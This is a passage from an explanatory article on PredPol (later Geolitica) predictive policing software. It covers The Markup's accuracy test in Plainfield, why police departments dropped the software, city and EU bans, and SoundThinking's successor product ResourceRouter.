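The reporters checked whether arrests rose when PredPol issued more predictions, which would suggest that the software had changed policing. They found no strong correlation between weekly predictions and arrests in any department they could test, and arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. PredPol may therefore have neither raised nor lowered arrests much, although the company claimed that patrolling the predicted areas would reduce them. But the test was weak because almost no department would disclose when officers had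 visited those areas.

Buena Vista, the low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, shows how hard it was to trace cause and effect. Police made 121 arrests there between January 2018 and mid-October 2020, many for domestic abuse and some for outstanding warrants or trespassing. Elgin's deputy police chief said that these incidents and 911 calls went into the algorithm, which then predicted crime at the complex every day. A feedback loop would begin this way. But he said officers spent time there because of other police programs, not PredPol. One arrest in the parking lot took place while a prediction was active, and he said the prediction had not led to it. Because a prediction was active every day, almost any arrest at Buena Vista would coincide with one, so the timing is very weak evidence that a prediction led to an arrest.

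### The accuracy test in Plainfield

PredPol could have protected likely victims, as MacDonald said it did, only if its boxes were in the right places. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in October 2023, tested this in Plainfield, the only city that had supplied enough dosage data. The reporters took 23,760 predictions from February 25 to December 18, 2018, and removed the 129 that officers had visited, since a patrol might have deterred the predicted crime. They compared the remaining 23,631 with the city's crime reports, enlarging the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

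The overall success rate was under 0.5 percent. It was 0.6 percent (32 of 5,722 predictions) for robbery and aggravated assault, which PredPol predicted together, and 0.1 percent for burglary. Including the boxes that officers had visited made no significant difference.

Those figures sound worse than they are, because PredPol issued 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in almost ten months. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct. Shifts overlapped, so one crime could match two predictions, but the maximum would still have been under 3 percent. In the founders' own Los Angeles trial, only about one prediction in a hundred had been correct.

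In its account of the methods, The Markup wrote that PredPol did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but it did not calculate how well the darts would have done. The following is the author's own rough estimate, which takes the city's area as six square miles. That is enough room for about 465 boxes of 600 by 600 feet. Plainfield recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or 0.47 a day, and each shift lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, which is 0.47 of a day. The chance that a random box contained one of these crimes during a random shift was therefore:

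0.47 × 0.47 ÷ 465 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

| Predicted crime | PredPol's success rate | Random boxes (author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Burglary | 0.1% | 0.04% |

By this estimate, PredPol did about twelve times better than chance for robbery and assault. For burglary, the crime that best suits the aftershock model, it correctly predicted 8 incidents, while random boxes would have matched about 4. A difference that small could easily be due to luck.

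Beating random boxes is a weak test, however, because no police department patrols at random. Crime is heavily concentrated, and The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. A map of last year's crimes would therefore beat random boxes easily and cost almost nothing. A useful test would compare PredPol with such a map, but the reporters did not run one.

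Evidence from elsewhere on that comparison is mixed. PredPol's formula beat human analysts in the founders' trials and detected more crime than the simple maps in most of the Baltimore simulations. But Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The R Street Institute concluded that it was hard to isolate what such an algorithm adds beyond "a well-drawn pin map".

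Plainfield is also only one city. Lalley wrote that when Elgin complained, the company had warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime, and it could say the same of Plainfield. The test also did not check whether predictions came true less often in Black or Latino neighborhoods than in White ones, which would have been evidence that PredPol overestimated the risk in Black or Latino neighborhoods. But Plainfield had fewer than 100 successful predictions in total, too few for a reliable comparison.

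### Field tests of other systems

Stronger evidence would come from experiments in which police act on predictions and researchers measure the effect on crime. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that tested a system in the field. The other 155 used only past data. Only three of the six field studies checked whether crime simply moved elsewhere, though the R Street Institute mistakenly reports in its summary that all six did.

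The review bears on PredPol only indirectly, because it excluded systems that used only police crime data. Five of the six field studies reported some benefit, but Lee and his coauthors warned that studies with favorable results are more likely to be published. In slides about the review, they asked whether the proven benefits were strong enough to offset the concerns about such systems, and answered: "Not there yet. In our opinion."

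The benefits of predictive policing could be small. In an experiment in Philadelphia, sending marked police cars to predicted areas cut property crime by 31 percent but did not reduce violent crime. Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University, who worked on the experiment, explained in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that the 31 percent amounted to three fewer crimes in three months.

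## What police departments, the company and lawmakers did

Most of the departments in the leaked data had dropped PredPol before anyone published an analysis of the data. The Markup found that only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers by December 2021, and two of those said they were paying for the software but no longer used it. These figures don't show how fast the company was losing customers overall, because MacDonald would not say how many it had and said that 38 was not an accurate count.

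### What the agencies said

Thirteen agencies answered the reporters' questions, and most of them said in a written statement that they no longer used PredPol. Elgin, Illinois, was the only one of the 38 agencies to express concern about who lived in the most-targeted neighborhoods. Its deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, likened the pattern to "policing bias-by-proxy". Elgin had already stopped using the software, though not necessarily because of bias. Its police chief's complaints in 2019 had been about how useful the software was.

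A police spokesman in Decatur, Georgia, defended PredPol, saying that the program, combined with officers' knowledge of where crime occurred, helped the department use its patrols more efficiently. Two Decatur neighborhoods, home to a third of the city's low-income households, had each received more than 11,000 predictions in two years.

Advocates in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known their police used PredPol. One of them, a pastor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, had chaired a citywide task force on diversity and inclusion the year before, and the software never came up. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it was a customer. Its attorney argued that criminals might outwit the software if they knew about it.

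The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that prosecutors did not tell its members when crime prediction software had led to charges. The National District Attorneys Association asked a few of its members, and none had heard of the software playing a part in a case. Reporters later asked the other 37 departments for an arrest that had resulted directly from a prediction, and none could name one, according to The Markup. Either predictions rarely led to arrests or nobody recorded it when they did, and in both cases a defendant would have had little to challenge in court.

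### Why departments dropped PredPol

Few departments explained in any detail why they had left. The table gives the reasons on record.

| Department | When it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | April 2020 | Budget constraints |
| Milpitas, California | By December 2021 | A 2014 evaluation called it "time consuming and impractical" |
| Tracy, California | By December 2021 | It "was not the program that we thought it was" |
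| Piscataway, New Jersey | By December 2021 | Not useful, or impossible to judge |
| West Springfield, Massachusetts | By December 2021 | Not useful, or impossible to judge |
| Elgin, Illinois | By December 2021 | None stated, though officers had doubted the predictions |
| Plainfield, New Jersey | By October 2023 | Little use and doubts about accuracy |

Los Angeles's decision to drop PredPol in the spring of 2020 mattered most because its police had helped create the software. The department blamed its budget, which is believable because the pandemic was cutting city revenues. But its inspector general had already reported that he could not determine whether the software worked. That finding probably made the decision easier, since a program that had clearly reduced crime would have been harder to cut. Members of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had also protested at a police commission meeting,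 with signs reading "Crime Data Is Racist".

Plainfield had paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and $15,500 for a second. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino told The Markup, adding that the money might have done more good in a summer mentoring program for children. City officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols and that the 129 recorded visits to prediction boxes were coincidences. But the company's website carried a testimonial from a now-retired Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. He also said a robbery had taken place ten feet from one, an incident Guarino did not recognize.

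Officials in some cities where police followed the predictions told The Markup that officers often drove to an area PredPol had flagged and did their paperwork there. This might still deter burglars, if seeing a police car is enough to deter them.

The way departments set up the software may have made it less useful. Nearly every agency combined different kinds of crime in one prediction. Grass Valley, California, mixed assaults and weapons offenses with commercial burglaries and car accidents, so an officer sent to a box there could not know what to look for. MacDonald said research supported combining crimes because several types can concentrate in the same places. Christopher Herrmann, a criminologist at John Jay College, disagreed, and a study of Philadelphia had found little overlap between the hot spots of different crimes. Police departments in Clovis, California; Birmingham, Alabama;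 and Fort Myers, Florida, also used PredPol to predict sexual assaults. The company advised against this use but did not block it.

The departments' complaints are weak evidence that PredPol did not reduce crime. Even if the founders' estimate from Los Angeles was right, the effect was small enough that a city the size of Milpitas could easily miss it in a year of its own crime figures. The complaints are better evidence that police did not find the product worth the trouble. Apart from Elgin's comment, they were about usefulness and money, not race.

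### Two cities ban the practice

City councils were more concerned about race. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. It had been one of PredPol's earliest customers, but its police chief had suspended the software in 2017. The ordinance still lets the council approve a system if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research and will not perpetuate bias. Oakland, the city in Lum and Isaac's simulation, also banned predictive policing in January 2021.

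Oakland's ordinance bans technology that uses existing data to forecast high-risk places and times or people likely to be connected to a crime. Because this definition is based on what the technology does, renaming a product does not exempt it. The ban does not cover software that only maps past crime, so a police commander may still use a map of last year's burglaries to send officers where the most occurred, although this could produce much the same disparity as PredPol's predictions.

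Both bans came before The Markup's analysis. In 2023, after news that another company was taking over PredPol's business, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation urged more cities to pass bans, arguing that the consolidation made them more urgent.

### The end of Geolitica

PredPol had also lost support among academics. In 2020, more than 1,400 mathematicians, including 13 professors, researchers and graduate students at UCLA, signed an open letter that singled out PredPol and asked colleagues not to work with police. MacDonald called it irresponsible for a whole profession to refuse to help protect vulnerable communities.

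After renaming itself Geolitica in 2021, the company shifted toward monitoring patrols. MacDonald now called "predictive policing", the source of the company's old name, a "misnomer". In a 2022 sales presentation to the police in San Ramon, California, which The Markup obtained, Geolitica offered three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. The cheaper ones offered services such as heat maps of where officers had been and let departments choose their own patrol locations. San Ramon bought the cheapest level.

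Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. WIRED reported the plan that September, but SoundThinking, a company formerly called ShotSpotter that sells a system of microphones for detecting gunfire, had already disclosed part of it. In the *SSTI Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held on August 8, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told investors that his company had hired Geolitica's engineers and was negotiating for Geolitica's patents, some other intellectual property and the transfer of its customers. SoundThinking did not hire Geolitica's senior leaders.

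### Did SoundThinking buy the prediction software?

SoundThinking's statements about what it acquired from Geolitica are hard to reconcile. In October 2023, its senior vice president, Sam Klepper, told The Markup that it "did not purchase any of Geolitica's crime prediction technology or source code". He said it would use some of Geolitica's algorithms but none of the code for modeling crime. But SoundThinking told investors in its annual report for 2023, filed with regulators on Form 10-K, that it had "acquired the primary technology and intellectual property of Geolitica". It repeated this in its report for 2024.

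Both statements could be true if the "primary technology" was the patrol management software that Geolitica had been promoting since 2021. But Klepper had denied buying any prediction technology, which would arguably include a patent on a forecasting method. Whether both statements are true therefore depends on which patents SoundThinking bought.

SoundThinking already had a way to predict crime. In 2018 it had bought HunchLab, PredPol's competitor, which it later renamed ShotSpotter Connect and then ResourceRouter. Geolitica's customers moved to that product and would still get crime forecasts, so it makes little practical difference what happened to PredPol's code.

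### What ResourceRouter does

SoundThinking says ResourceRouter directs each officer to the place in their beat likely to have the highest risk of crime during the shift. This is place-based prediction, although the company calls it directed patrol. Analysts and supervisors review the assignments, and a timer shows the officer how long to stay, often 15 minutes. The company says a visit that short can deter crime for hours.

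Two features of ResourceRouter might spread patrols more evenly than PredPol did. First, it picks a location within each beat, so quiet beats get directed patrols too. The overall pattern could still be uneven, because police departments often assign more officers and draw smaller beats in areas with more recorded crime. Second, it uses machine learning on several years of crime records and, unlike PredPol, adds other information about times, places and events. SoundThinking says its crime data is "less susceptible to enforcement bias" and that the product guards against both over-policing and under-policing.

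Careful selection could remove drug possession and similar offenses, but it would not correct for differences in how often victims call the police.

ResourceRouter could add a new distortion in cities that have ShotSpotter, because it uses the gunshots that ShotSpotter's microphones detect. Cities pay for ShotSpotter by the square mile, so it may cover only some neighborhoods. SoundThinking cites research suggesting that residents do not report about 80 percent of the gunshots ShotSpotter detects. If that is right, the same amount of gunfire would leave about five times as many records in a neighborhood with microphones as in one that depended on 911 calls. Unless the model corrects for this, it would send more patrols to some neighborhoods partly because they have microphones.

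Outsiders have no leaked ResourceRouter predictions to test any of this with. But police departments may now hold records that The Markup could rarely get for PredPol. ResourceRouter logs the time, place and tactics of every directed patrol, so a public records request might show where officers actually went.

SoundThinking (2025) announced in April that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled during 2024. It credited new features that put building gate codes, warrants and "possible gang areas" on officers' phones. It did not give the number of customers or mention Geolitica, whose customers had begun moving to ResourceRouter shortly before and probably accounted for some of the growth. The announcement also quoted a police commander in South Bend, Indiana, who said the product had been instrumental in reducing violent crime there. PredPol had collected similar testimonials,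 and Plainfield's shows that they can be weak evidence.

### Congress and the Justice Department

Federal money had helped predictive policing spread. The Markup found that the Justice Department had given predictive policing grants to at least 11 cities since 2009, including several PredPol customers. Los Angeles alone received $3 million for various projects.

In January 2024, a group of Democrats in Congress led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke cited The Markup's findings in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland. They asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that police use of the systems would not have a discriminatory impact. The letter had no legal force. It also concerned only federal grants, so it would not have affected a police department like Plainfield's if the city paid for the software itself.

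The Justice Department did not announce a halt. In December 2024 it published a report on AI in criminal justice that discussed the risks of predictive policing and recommended safeguards. President Biden had ordered that report in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

The legal basis for the lawmakers' request has since weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and the Justice Department's regulations had long extended the ban to practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Private citizens cannot sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the government. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its own Title VI rules. The Markup had shown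 a disparate impact but had no evidence of intent, so its findings would now be much less useful in a federal civil rights complaint.

State laws have not filled the gap on crime prediction. California and Utah passed laws in 2025 on how police use AI, but these concern police reports, requiring officers to disclose when AI has helped write one.

### The European Union's ban

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that help humans assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

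PredPol would generally have been legal under this rule, because it predicted where crime would happen rather than who would commit it. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, confirm that the ban doesn't normally cover place-based prediction. The ban could apply if a system used the risk of a place to judge a person, for example by scoring someone as a likely offender because of where they live.

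Because of the word "solely", even a system that makes predictions about people may be lawful if it also relies on other evidence. The European Parliament's 2023 draft did not have that limit and covered groups as well as individuals. The final law instead classifies many of the remaining systems that assess individuals as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. That category also concerns assessments of people, so a PredPol-style map could fall outside it too. None of these rules apply to an American police department using American software in the United States.

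### Prediction without the name

Law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup in 2021 that crime prediction would continue as part of the data platforms that large companies sell to police. "They're just not going to call it predictive policing," he said. Microsoft, Accenture and ShotSpotter had all promoted predictive policing products but distanced themselves from the term when the reporters called.

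SoundThinking's business in 2026 largely fits that forecast. It sells ResourceRouter alongside gunshot detection, license plate readers, case management software and a search engine for more than a billion police records. In June 2026, it announced Field Agent, an "AI layer" meant to connect the data across its platform. With Geolitica gone, few companies sell crime prediction as a standalone product.

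Cities can respond to crime predictions without adding patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts used risk terrain modeling, which compares crime records with land use to find features of a place that may attract crime. They found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organization then used the data to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Geolitica and SoundThinking advertised that their patrol products could include elements of this method, but police using those products still respond to forecasts by sending officers.

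Other agencies are making predictions about people. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Border Patrol was using license plate readers and an algorithm to flag drivers whose travel patterns looked suspicious. Such a system would be harder to audit than PredPol's predictions about places. An outsider looking for a racial disparity would need to know which drivers the algorithm had flagged and which it had not, and an agency is unlikely to leave those records on an open server, where PredPol's predictions were found.
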